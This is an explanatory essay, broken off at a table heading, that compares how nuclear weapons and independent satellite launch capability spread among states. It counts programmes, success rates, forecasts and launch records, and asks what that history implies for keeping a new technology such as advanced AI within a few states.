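# How nuclear weapons and satellite launch spread between states, and what this implies for controlling a new technology

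## What is being compared, and when does a state "have" the capability?

Nuclear weapons and satellite launchers both rest on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and a rocket that lifts a weather satellite shares most of its technology with one that carries a warhead. Since 1945 ten states have built nuclear weapons, and since 1957 about fourteen have put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets. Few states have done either, even though the basic science has been public for decades. This history is relevant to whether a few states can keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to themselves.

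Spread, or diffusion, means that more states acquire a capability, by whatever route. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides spread into four stages: new users gain access to a technology, put it into production, integrate it into their existing systems, and then face other states' efforts to contain or reverse what they have done. A state can stall at any point after gaining access.

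### Fissile material, the bottleneck for a bomb

Nuclear weapons and power reactors both rely on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium or plutonium nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain this reaction explosively, and the two that matter for weapons are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The chapters on the bomb use "fissile material" to mean these two. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes obtaining such material, by production or theft, as necessary but technically difficult. A state without it has no weapon, even if it has spent years training physicists and studying designs.

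A state can obtain fissile material for a weapon by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. NTI's *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from a US non-profit, divides the nuclear fuel cycle into a front end before the reactor and a back end after it. Enrichment belongs to the front end. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and around 90 percent for weapons. The two main uranium isotopes are almost identical chemically, so the plant has to separate them by a very slight difference in mass. Plutonium comes from the back end. A reactor produces it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the rest of the spent fuel.

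Both kinds of plant have civilian uses, which can hide a weapons programme. India used a breeder reactor programme as civilian cover and obtained a reprocessing facility that then served its weapons programme, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that now enrich uranium, make this problem worse. The Encyclopedia of Military Science's entry *Proliferation, Nuclear* notes that the same set-up can enrich uranium for civilian or military use, in a fairly small building that outsiders have difficulty finding.

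Nuclear material was a bottleneck from the start. Officials on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, tried to buy up the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore. Soviet spies gave Moscow a reasonably complete picture of the American work, but according to the Encyclopedia of Military Science, the supply of raw materials was still the main limit on the first Soviet plutonium bomb. Today the material is not scarce worldwide, but it is scarce for a state that has no plant to make it and can neither persuade a state with a plant to supply it nor steal it from one. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports stocks of roughly 1,250 tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 tons of separated plutonium in more than 20 countries, at least twice as many countries as have built weapons.

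### What reaching orbit demands

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as it falls. In low Earth orbit that takes about 7.8 kilometres per second (ESA, *Types of orbits*, 2020). The launcher has to carry its cargo up through the atmosphere and then accelerate it sideways to that speed, which is the larger part of the job. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, the astronaut Don Pettit points out that the International Space Station is only about 400 kilometres up, and that the difficulty lies in the energy.

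The rocket equation gives the size of the problem:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Efficiency figures from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, correspond to an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second for liquid hydrogen and oxygen and about 2.9 for propellants that can be stored at room temperature. For a Δv of 7.8 kilometres per second, the rocket can keep about 17 percent of its starting mass in the first case and about 7 percent in the second. That remainder has to include the tanks, engines, electronics and satellite, and the calculation ignores the speed lost to gravity and air resistance on the way up. In practice, according to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, a rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90 percent propellant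 and less than 2 percent useful payload.

The launcher is therefore built from two or more rockets, called stages, that fire in turn. Each drops away when empty so that the next does not have to carry dead weight. This solves the mass problem, but the stages must separate cleanly and the next engine must light in flight. North Korea's 1998 launch attempt failed when the third stage malfunctioned, and in 2009 the third stage either did not separate or did not ignite.

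The remaining requirement is guidance. According to Pettit, a rocket will not reach its intended orbit if its engines miss their target by about 0.2 percent.

### Why a launcher is most of a missile, but not all of it

A long-range ballistic missile also carries its payload above the atmosphere and releases it to coast. The Space Review's *A space launch vehicle by any other name…* expresses the difference between a missile and a satellite launcher as a ratio, Q, which is the payload's speed when the booster burns out divided by the speed needed to stay in orbit at that height. The payload follows an arc back to the ground if Q is below 1 and can go into orbit if Q is above 1. Every satellite launcher can therefore reach the speed a missile needs, and engineers could in theory reduce its burnout speed for that use.

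Ballistic missiles and satellite launchers also share hardware. Elleman's *Prelude to an ICBM?* lists powerful engines, light and strong airframes, inertial guidance and payload-release mechanisms. The Soviet R-7 began flight trials as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in May 1957, and a converted R-7 launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The first 96 Soviet satellite launches used modified ICBMs, and every ICBM design the United States has put into service has also launched satellites, according to 38 North's *Satellites, Warheads and Rockets* (2016).

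However, states have turned missiles into satellite launchers and hardly ever the reverse. One reason is that a warhead must survive extreme heat and stress during re-entry, which requires special materials that engineers have to test in real flights. A satellite launcher never has to bring its payload back. Another reason is that a missile must fire with little or no warning, while launch crews spend days or weeks preparing a satellite launcher and can wait for good weather. A rocket's propellants are therefore a clue to its purpose. Hydrogen and oxygen perform best but need extreme cold, and a missile that sits in a silo for years needs a propellant that can be stored that long.

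A satellite launcher can also be hard to conceal if used as a missile. The Unha-3, with which North Korea first reached orbit in December 2012, would weigh more than 90 tons as a missile. 38 North's *North Korea Launches Another Large Rocket* (2016) judges that too heavy for a practical mobile launcher, and adds that any North Korean silo would lie within 200 kilometres of the coast, exposed to a first strike. The rocket's upper stages, built for the gentle final push into orbit, would also reduce its range by some 800 kilometres on a missile's steeper path.

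Elleman concludes that satellite launches have never been decisive in developing a long-range missile, and that even a proven launcher would need half a dozen or more test flights as a missile before it was fit for combat. China fits this conclusion less well, as he more or less admits. Its CZ-2 launcher shared booster rockets with the DF-5 missile and flew four times during a six-year gap in DF-5 tests, which probably helped the missile's development. But the DF-4, from which China derived its first satellite launcher, became combat-ready only in 1980, ten years after that launcher reached orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space* is right that the platforms which launch satellites can deliver nuclear weapons, but a launcher does not give a state a missile its armed forces could rely on.

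### First success and usable capability

For both nuclear weapons and satellite launch, succeeding once is different from being able to do it reliably, and the date a state acquired the capability depends a good deal on which we count.

A state can be counted as having the bomb from its first test or from its first usable weapon. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful and denied that it was a weapon; it tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan, by contrast, probably had weapons well before its first test in 1998. A list of states that have openly tested omits Israel, which has never admitted to an arsenal that most observers date to the 1960s, and South Africa, which built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the early 1990s. The usable weapon is the better threshold for capability, but its date usually rests on intelligence estimates,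 whereas others can detect a test. Neither threshold covers nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having done so.

A state could be said to have launch capability when it first reaches orbit, or only once its launcher works repeatedly. The standard count uses the first independent orbital launch, in which a state places a satellite in orbit with a rocket it developed and controls itself. North Korea met this standard in December 2012 after four failures, although the satellite never worked. It reached orbit again in February 2016, but that satellite was soon tumbling. 38 North found that in the American, Soviet, Chinese and French programmes, a new long-range missile or launcher was more likely to fail than to succeed over its first half-dozen flights. One success therefore puts a state on the list but is weak evidence that its next launch will succeed.

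### Four ways to get there

The first route is for a state to develop the capability itself. A programme is indigenous if the state developed and made its essential parts at home. Few programmes are purely indigenous, and even the Manhattan Project had considerable early support from Britain and Canada.

Direct transfer occurs when one state deliberately gives another a capability or its essential parts. For example, Soviet technicians helped China's bomb programme until the two governments fell out. China then continued alone and tested a bomb in 1964. Sensitive nuclear assistance is a form of direct transfer in which one state helps another with weapon design, weapon-usable material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It does not include supplying a research reactor under safeguards, which is much more common.

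Theft, including spying, needs separate treatment because the owner does not consent. What is stolen also tends to be less useful than it seems. Soviet administrators did not fully trust what their spies brought them and made their scientists replicate it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but the plans were incomplete and, as Montgomery stresses, came without tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and not from blueprints.

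States can also inherit nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with nuclear weapons on their soil, and all three agreed to transfer them to Russia. Whether they ever "had" the bomb depends on the definition. Montgomery counts South Africa as the only state to have disarmed after truly possessing nuclear weapons, which implies that these three never did.

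Real cases mix the routes. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. These sales were direct transfers if the Pakistani state backed them, but closer to smuggling if he acted on his own, which the weak oversight of him makes possible. The American Redstone rocket, forerunner of the launcher that carried the first US satellite, derived from the German V-2. North Korea's 1998 rocket used an engine from a Soviet air-defence missile. How much a rocket can rely on foreign technology and still count as a state's own is a matter of judgement, so lists of states with the capability can differ.

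### The rules: NPT, safeguards and MTCR

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed members: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons, and the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the treaty forbids them to build weapons but allows enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes.

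Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can miss a large programme, such as the one Iraq, an NPT member, hid until shortly before the Gulf War.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987 is an informal agreement among supplier states to restrict exports of missile and rocket technology. Each member applies its own export controls to a common list, and the strictest controls fall on systems that can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres. The list includes satellite launchers as well as missiles, although the guidelines describe the regime as "not designed to impede national space programs" that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction.

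### The argument from the two cases

The case for optimism about control goes like this:

1. Few states acquired either capability.
2. The states that had it handed little of it to others.
3. So a new dual-use technology might also stay within a few states.

The first step is to count the states that have each capability. The count depends on the thresholds above, and interpreting it requires knowing how many states tried. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan all pursued nuclear weapons research without building a weapon. A low total is stronger evidence that nuclear weapons are hard to build if these states failed than if they lost interest.

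The record on the second step is less tidy than the summary. Montgomery, drawing on work by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, cites at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002. Even if little had changed hands, that would not show that withholding technology limited the number of states with the capability. Supply-side control denies states the materials, equipment or knowledge they need, while demand-side control uses guarantees, rewards, norms or threats to change whether they want the capability. Either could keep the number low, and so could a simple lack of interest.

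The third step is an analogy, and Montgomery comes closest to advocating it. He argues that earlier waves of technology did not set off runaway proliferation, so people should be sceptical of claims that 3-D printing, AI or remote sensing will do so. But his claim is narrower than step 3, because it concerns only how those technologies will affect the spread of nuclear weapons. He says the technologies themselves are spreading and that their digital form makes them harder to control. The analogy between the bomb and a new technology also depends on the new technology having some equivalent of fissile material that newcomers cannot do without and its present owners can withhold.

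## How many states built nuclear weapons, and how many tried?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. The test years and warhead numbers in the table below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The other dates come from *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, an attempt by the political scientists Jo and Gartzke (2006) to date every nuclear weapons programme up to 2002.

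| State | Programme began | First test | First usable weapon, where the date differs | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1943 | 1949 | – | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | – | 225 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | – | 370 |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | – | 620 |
| Israel | 1955 | none acknowledged | 1966 or 1967 (uncertain) | 90 |
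| India | 1964, again in 1972 | 1974 | 1988 | 190 |
| South Africa | 1971 | none acknowledged | 1979 (uncertain) | 0 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1998 | 1987 (uncertain) | 170 |
| North Korea | 1982 | 2006 | – | 60 |

The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are uncertain because all three built their first weapons in secret. Jo and Gartzke chose 1966 for Israel because by then it had all the components ready to assemble. The historian Avner Cohen, who interviewed people from the Israeli programme, dates the first device to 1967 and deployment to 1969. The date for Pakistan is based on a strong hint from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who was not a neutral source. South Africa's date is probably the most reliable because, according to the Encyclopedia of Military Science, its government later gave the IAEA evidence about the programme.

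Jo and Gartzke count India as a nuclear state from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly and dispersal to air bases, rather than from its 1974 explosion. By their dates, Pakistan had a usable weapon a year before India, even though India's first explosion came 24 years before Pakistan's. Both dates are estimates, and they are too uncertain to establish which country was first when they differ by only a year.

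### Why nine states have the bomb today

South Africa is the state that built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. President F. W. de Klerk decided in November 1989 to stop making bombs, and on 26 February 1990 he ordered officials to end the programme and dismantle the weapons. None remained when South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that South Africa dismantled six warheads in 1989, but he seems to confuse the date of the decision to stop production with the date of the dismantling.

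Researchers disagree on whether to count Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which handed their Soviet weapons to Russia. Ariel Levite classed them as states that attained the bomb and renounced it, which would raise the total to thirteen. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* leaves them out because they never had operational control of the weapons.

Control of nuclear weapons is a better test of whether a state is a nuclear power than having them on its territory. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. The bombs stay in American custody, and nobody counts Belgium as a nuclear power. Belarus may now be hosting Russian nuclear weapons again. Its president claimed in December 2024 that it had dozens, but a year later Kristensen and Korda still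 knew of no conclusive public images of them. Even if the weapons are there, Belarus would not join the list of nuclear powers unless it could use them without Russia. The three former Soviet republics inherited their weapons, so they are in any case poor evidence of how hard the bomb is to build.

### How many states tried

Attempts to build nuclear weapons are harder to count than successes, because an attempt can be anything from a few exploratory studies to a working enrichment plant. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 states had at least explored the possibility of a weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Summaries of the paper differ on how many states launched a programme. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published the paper, gives 17, while the James Martin Center's website gives 16.

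Our World in Data, which uses Bleek's data, classes a state as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether getting them is possible and desirable, or if they build up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme. A state is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire either weapons or the ability to build them at short notice (nuclear latency). This definition can lower the success rate calculated from the data, because a state that wanted only latency, and achieved it, counts as having pursued the bomb without getting it.

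Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, also built a dataset with three stages on the way to a weapon (exploring, pursuing and acquiring), but they define the stages differently. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, later built a model to predict which states might seek the bomb, and checked it against Singh and Way's categories as the "truth" about each state's past. If a state is in the wrong category, a prediction that matches the error is counted as correct.

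Jo and Gartzke count programmes and find 21. Ten belong to the states in the table above. The other eleven states, with the years in which they had programmes, are:

- Germany (1941–45) and Japan (1943–45)
- Sweden (1946–69)
- Yugoslavia (1953–63 and 1982–87)
- Taiwan (1967–76) and South Korea (1971–75)
- Iraq (1973–2002)
- Iran (1974–78 and from 1984)
- Argentina (1976–90) and Brazil (1978–90)
- Romania (1981–89)

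They count a programme as starting when a state's top decision-maker authorises it. This is usually impossible to establish for states that hid their work, so for those they use the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased, and buying a power reactor can count. They date Iraq's programme to 1973 because Iraq was then negotiating to buy reactors from France, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans says its secret bomb project started only after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Using visible activity as the test probably includes some states that had not yet decided to build a weapon.

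Levite's list is wider still. Apart from the former Soviet republics, it adds ten states to Jo and Gartzke's 21, including Canada, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, Egypt and Libya. The success rate depends heavily on which list one uses:

| Who counts as having tried | States that tried | States that built the bomb | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the possibility (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
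| On Levite's wider list, without the former Soviet republics | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Had a programme (Jo and Gartzke, data to 2002) | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| The same, with North Korea's later success | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Launched a programme (Bleek) | 17 (or 16) | 10 | 59% (or 63%) |

These rates measure different things, so none of them is the single correct one. The 32 percent rate groups states that failed with states that considered building a weapon and decided against it. The 59 percent rate is a better measure of difficulty, and it is surprisingly high, since it means that more than half of the states that launched a programme got the bomb.

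The optimistic argument about control starts from the premise that few states acquired the capability. The number is low mainly because most states never started a programme, and much less because some started and failed. Of the 192 countries in Jo and Gartzke's figures on technical capacity, about 160 never explored building a bomb, by Bleek's count. Another 14 explored it without launching a programme, and 7 launched one but ended without a weapon. Many of the 160 were too small or too poor for the question to arise.

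### Later projects did worse

Building a nuclear bomb should get easier with time, because the physics is public, engineers everywhere are better trained, and smugglers sell equipment that the Manhattan Project had to invent. George Tenet, a former CIA director, claimed that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power.

Hymans tested this expectation in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. He looked only at "dedicated" projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the highest political level to produce a bomb, and found 17. For each, he measured the years from the start to the first big explosion, to the first working weapon if there was no test, or to the project's end.

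| Hymans's dedicated projects | Number | Succeeded | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun before about 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Begun since | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

The ten later projects include Iran's, whose outcome was open when he wrote. The early projects were quicker and less prone to failure than the later ones, the opposite of what we would expect if technical difficulty had been the main factor deciding who got the bomb.

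Hymans says that the fall in the success rate survives other ways of coding the cases. A rough check using Jo and Gartzke's dates supports this, though the fall is smaller. They count twelve programmes begun before 1970, because they include Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan, and seven of the twelve produced a bomb. Three of the nine begun since then did. The success rate therefore falls from 58 to 33 percent, compared with 100 to 30 percent in Hymans's count. Hymans's early rate is 100 percent only because the count leaves out every early programme that a state lost in a war or chose to end.

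There is stronger evidence that later programs took longer to succeed. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, and counting India up to its 1974 test, the early successes took about 8 years on average and the later ones about 16. However, there are only three later successes, and the higher average comes entirely from Pakistan, which took 15 years, and North Korea, which took 24. South Africa took 8 years, no longer than China.

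Hymans doubts that the NPT explains the change. Its inspections and export bans were weak until after the 1991 Gulf War, and projects had already been slowing down for years by then. He also rules out money as the explanation. The states that failed were richer per person, on average, than those that succeeded, and Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade, ten times Tenet's figure, without making any highly enriched uranium.

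His own explanation is the way the projects were managed. In the American, Soviet, British and French projects, scientists and engineers had a large say over their own work, even under Stalin. Most later projects were in states where rulers could easily overrule the specialists and did so. Iraq's leadership divided and bullied its scientists until they lost motivation, and the project came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers.

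China looks like a counterexample, since Mao's government was as intrusive as any. Hymans answers that General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project, protected his experts and put skill ahead of political loyalty. They finished the bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule. The Cultural Revolution began two years later, sending many scientists to work on farms and holding back the nuclear submarine project.

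This is plausible, but it is hard to establish with 17 cases, and a failed project will nearly always look mismanaged in retrospect. The "failed" cases also include Taiwan, which gave up reprocessing in 1976 under foreign pressure, and South Korea, which ratified the NPT in 1975 after receiving American guarantees of protection. Neither had reached the point where bad management would have stopped it. North Korea did get the bomb, under one of the most personal dictatorships in existence. That is consistent with Hymans's argument, because he claims only that such states usually take longer and fail more often.

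A more basic problem is that the two groups contain different kinds of state. Industrial powers with strong scientific establishments ran most of the early projects, while developing countries ran most of the later ones. The averages could therefore get worse even if the task became easier for any given state, because weaker states were now attempting it. No country like Sweden or Japan has made a determined attempt since 1970, so we cannot tell whether the bomb has become easier for such a country to build.

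Hymans's data are strong evidence against the claim that building a bomb had become easy, or that falling technical barriers would by themselves produce a steady stream of new nuclear states. The data do not show that building one became harder. But forty years after Hiroshima, a government with money, oil and a strong motive could still spend a decade trying and achieve almost nothing.

### What the forecasters expected

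Forecasters in the early nuclear age mostly expected many more nuclear states than there turned out to be, but their first famous mistake was expecting the Soviet bomb too late. Robichaud recounts that a 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

After that, pessimism became normal. *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings paper by Moeed Yusuf, surveyed the forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that the great majority of classified and academic studies described further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, gave the usual reason in 1960: "no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to. This was roughly true when he wrote it, but only three states had arsenals, and France had just carried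 out its first test. The first few states to build a weapon are likely to be the ones that wanted it most, so their record is a poor guide to what later states will do.

President Kennedy gave the best-known warning in March 1963. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that he warned of up to 25 new nuclear states within a decade, while Asterisk gives the figure as 15 to 25 states by the 1970s. Both forecasts were far too high. At the end of 1975 there were six nuclear-armed states, or seven counting India's device.

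The study behind the warning was a good deal better. A month earlier the Defense Department had told Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, which would have made twelve in all. It named them, so its forecast can be marked:

| Named in the Defense Department's 1963 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| China, Israel | Built the bomb by 1973 |
| India, South Africa | Built it later |
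| Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Never built it |

The Pentagon's forecast did poorly by its deadline, when only two of the eight states it named had built the bomb. But it named four of the six states that have built one since 1963, missing only Pakistan and North Korea. Its analysts also had a fair idea of what might hold states back. According to Knox and Squassoni, they listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure. They were least successful in guessing what would come next. The study suggested that the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five and that many more countries could then build one, but that spread did not happen.

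The same thing happened after India's test. The CIA had earlier thought that only one more country might build nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976. A year after the test, it listed ten candidates. Three states have built the bomb since then. The surprise tests of 1949 and 1974 showed that building a bomb was easier than people had thought, and forecasters seem to have concluded each time that states able to build one would soon do so.

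Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to avert, and the CIA was listing states with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they would. Governments then acted on the warnings. The United States set up a task force on proliferation after China's test, and the NPT followed in 1968. The forecasts may therefore look wrong partly because they helped to prevent what they described. Still, the number of states able to build a bomb was a bad guide to the number that would.

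### Where the count stands in 2026

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (June 2026) lists the same nine nuclear-armed states as before. North Korea, which tested in 2006, is still the most recent. It withdrew from the NPT and used plants that had been under safeguards to make its weapons.

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI estimates that 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. A separate count for the Federation of American Scientists, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), gives the same totals but lists 3,912 warheads as deployed, which was SIPRI's figure for the previous year.

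Russia and the United States have almost 86 percent of all nuclear warheads, and the other seven states have about 1,725 between them. Several of these smaller arsenals are growing. China added about 20 warheads in 2025, and North Korea, with around 60, has enough fissile material for at least 30 more. The worldwide total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones enter service, and SIPRI expects that to change in the coming years.

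The NPT has 191 parties, but their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. Panda (2025) argues in *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* that the states to watch are now American allies that have begun to doubt American protection. He thinks a nuclear-armed Germany, Poland, South Korea or Japan may be unlikely. If one of them tried to build a weapon, Hymans's 17-year average would be a poor guide to how long it would take, because the later projects he studied belonged mostly to much weaker states.

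## How many states can launch a satellite on their own?

By the usual count, fourteen states have put a satellite into orbit on their own rocket. The dates are more certain than those for nuclear weapons, because other countries can track anything in orbit, whereas a state can hide a weapon. North Korea said it had put satellites into orbit in 1998 and 2009, but foreign governments concluded both times that nothing had reached orbit. Counts differ because people disagree about which state should be credited with some of the rockets.

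| | State | First orbital launch | Rocket | Launched from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet Union | 4 October 1957 | Sputnik-PS | Baikonur, now in Kazakhstan |
| 2 | United States | 1 February 1958 | Juno I | Cape Canaveral |
| 3 | France | 26 November 1965 | Diamant A | Hammaguir, Algeria |
| 4 | Japan | 11 February 1970 | Lambda-4S | Uchinoura |
| 5 | China | 24 April 1970 | Long March 1 | Jiuquan |
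| 6 | United Kingdom | 28 October 1971 | Black Arrow | Woomera, Australia |
| 7 | India | 18 July 1980 | SLV | Sriharikota |
| 8 | Israel | 19 September 1988 | Shavit | Palmachim |
| 9 | Iran | 2 February 2009 | Safir | Semnan |
| 10 | Italy | 13 February 2012 | Vega | Kourou, French Guiana |
| 11 | North Korea | 12 December 2012 | Unha-3 | Sohae |
| 12 | South Korea | 30 January 2013 | Naro-1 | Goheung |
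| 13 | New Zealand | 21 January 2018 | Electron | Mahia |
| 14 | Germany | 5 September 2026 | Spectrum | Andøya, Norway |

The dates are in universal time. In Florida, the first American satellite went up on the evening of 31 January.

### The German launch

Spectrum belongs to Isar Aerospace, a Bavarian company founded only eight years before the flight. *First orbital flight of the SPECTRUM commercial launch vehicle from Germany* (2026), published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), confirms the date and reports that the satellites reached their target orbits. ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* also confirms the launch, but lists six satellites rather than DLR's five. Five is probably right, since Isar Aerospace's *Press Kit Mission Onward and Upward* names five satellites and one experiment.

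It was the rocket's second flight. The first, in March 2025, lasted about 30 seconds. Isar traced that crash to a vent valve that opened unintentionally and a loss of control over the rocket's orientation, according to The Indian Express' *German private rocket reaches orbit from Western Europe for first time*. On the second flight, the upper stage took just over seven minutes to reach an elliptical orbit between roughly 180 and 500 kilometres up. It then fired again to make the orbit circular, and released the satellites about two hours after lift-off.

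The flight is better credited to Germany than to Norway, though sources disagree. The defence publisher Janes reported it as Norway's achievement because the rocket left from Norwegian soil, while the German research ministry announced that "Germany has spaceflight capabilities" (Tamsut 2026, *German company successfully launches rocket to space*). If the launch site decided the matter, France's first launch would belong to Algeria and Britain's to Australia, and the Marshall Islands would be on the list because SpaceX once launched from there. A host with no rocket cannot launch anything, but it can refuse permission, so Germany does depend on Norway for now.

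### Whose rocket was it?

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over most of its rocket industry and replaced it on the list of launching states, as it did on the list of nuclear powers. Ukraine inherited a smaller share of the industry, including the factory that made the Tsyklon and Zenit rockets. Some lists count Ukraine separately, starting from a Tsyklon-3 launch on 28 September 1991, a month after it declared independence. But Ukraine had no launch site, so its rockets flew from Russia, Kazakhstan or a converted drilling rig in the Pacific, and the rupture with Russia effectively ended production after 2015. Ukraine still has a better claim to be counted as a launching state than as a nuclear power, because it could build new rockets.

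The European Space Agency (ESA) first reached orbit on 24 December 1979 with Ariane 1. Lists of states leave it out because it is an organisation. It had eleven member countries at the time, and counting them all would add seven that have never reached orbit with a rocket of their own: Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. France had already qualified for the lists with its Diamant rocket, and moved its launcher work into ESA between 1975 and 1980.

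Italy is on the list because of Vega, a small ESA launcher. Italy led the development and paid for most of it, but other ESA members contributed, and Vega flies from French Guiana. An Italian team used an American Scout rocket to put a satellite into orbit in December 1964, a year before France. The list rightly excludes that launch, because the United States had built the rocket, which was the difficult part.

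South Korea first reached orbit in 2013 with Naro-1, but that rocket had a Russian first stage. South Korea's own rocket, Nuri, first put satellites into orbit on 21 June 2022. Using the later date leaves the total at fourteen states but moves South Korea behind New Zealand.

New Zealand's place in the count is the most debatable. Rocket Lab, which makes Electron, began in New Zealand and did much of the rocket's development there, but its headquarters are in the United States, so one could reasonably call Electron an American rocket that takes off from Mahia. Germany's case is simpler because Isar is a German company, though the head of the German Space Agency said that Isar had not developed Spectrum under a government contract. ESA did co-fund the development, however, and the German government bought a launch. According to Reuters' *German space rocket reaches orbit in Europe's first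 commercial launch*, Isar had also just secured about €200 million more from ESA for new rockets and test facilities.

Britain clearly qualified, but its government had already cancelled the Black Arrow programme when the rocket put the satellite Prospero into orbit in October 1971. No British rocket has reached orbit since. The figure of fourteen is therefore the number of states that have ever launched a satellite on their own.

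### Eleven, fourteen or seventeen

The total depends on how we settle these cases. Three reasonable rules give three answers:

| Rule | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A rocket from the state's own programme, with every stage built at home | 11 |
| Middle | The same, plus rockets with a foreign stage, rockets by companies that developed them in the country, and joint rockets whose development the country led | 14 |
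| Loose | The same, plus ESA, with Russia and Ukraine listed separately from the Soviet Union | 17 |

The strict rule excludes Italy, New Zealand and Germany, and counts South Korea from 2022. It is the closest to the standard definition of independent orbital launch. Several of the eleven states it counts relied on foreign designs or components, so an even stricter rule could shorten the list. The loose rule produces seventeen entries, but one is an organisation and another is a country that no longer exists. Leaving out Britain because it gave up the capability lowers each total by one.

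The middle rule is the most useful for the question of control. A government trying to stop rocket technology from spreading must consider foreign companies as well as foreign governments. Once a company has a working launcher, the state where it is based can regulate it, buy from it or, in an emergency, take it over.

The choice of rule mostly affects recent entries. All nine states that reached orbit before 2012 pass the strict test. Of the five that have done so since, only North Korea passed it on the date in the table. The other four reached orbit through a joint European project, a rocket with a Russian first stage or a private company.

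A count of states also leaves out the spread of launch capability within them. In April 1990 Orbital Sciences, an American firm, became the first company to reach orbit with a rocket it had developed privately. SpaceX followed in 2008. By September 2026 at least fourteen private companies had reached orbit this way, in the United States, China, India, New Zealand and Germany. When India's Skyroot succeeded on its first attempt in July 2026, the number of states didn't change because India was already on the list.

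The total is also a poor guide to who does the launching. According to Isar figures reported by Tamsut, the United States made 198 launches in 2025 and Europe made eight. Britain, which launched its only satellite in 1971, counts as much toward the total as the United States.

### Who tried and has not succeeded

Seven states have started work on a launcher, or have a company that did, without reaching orbit so far:

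| State | Outcome |
|---|---|
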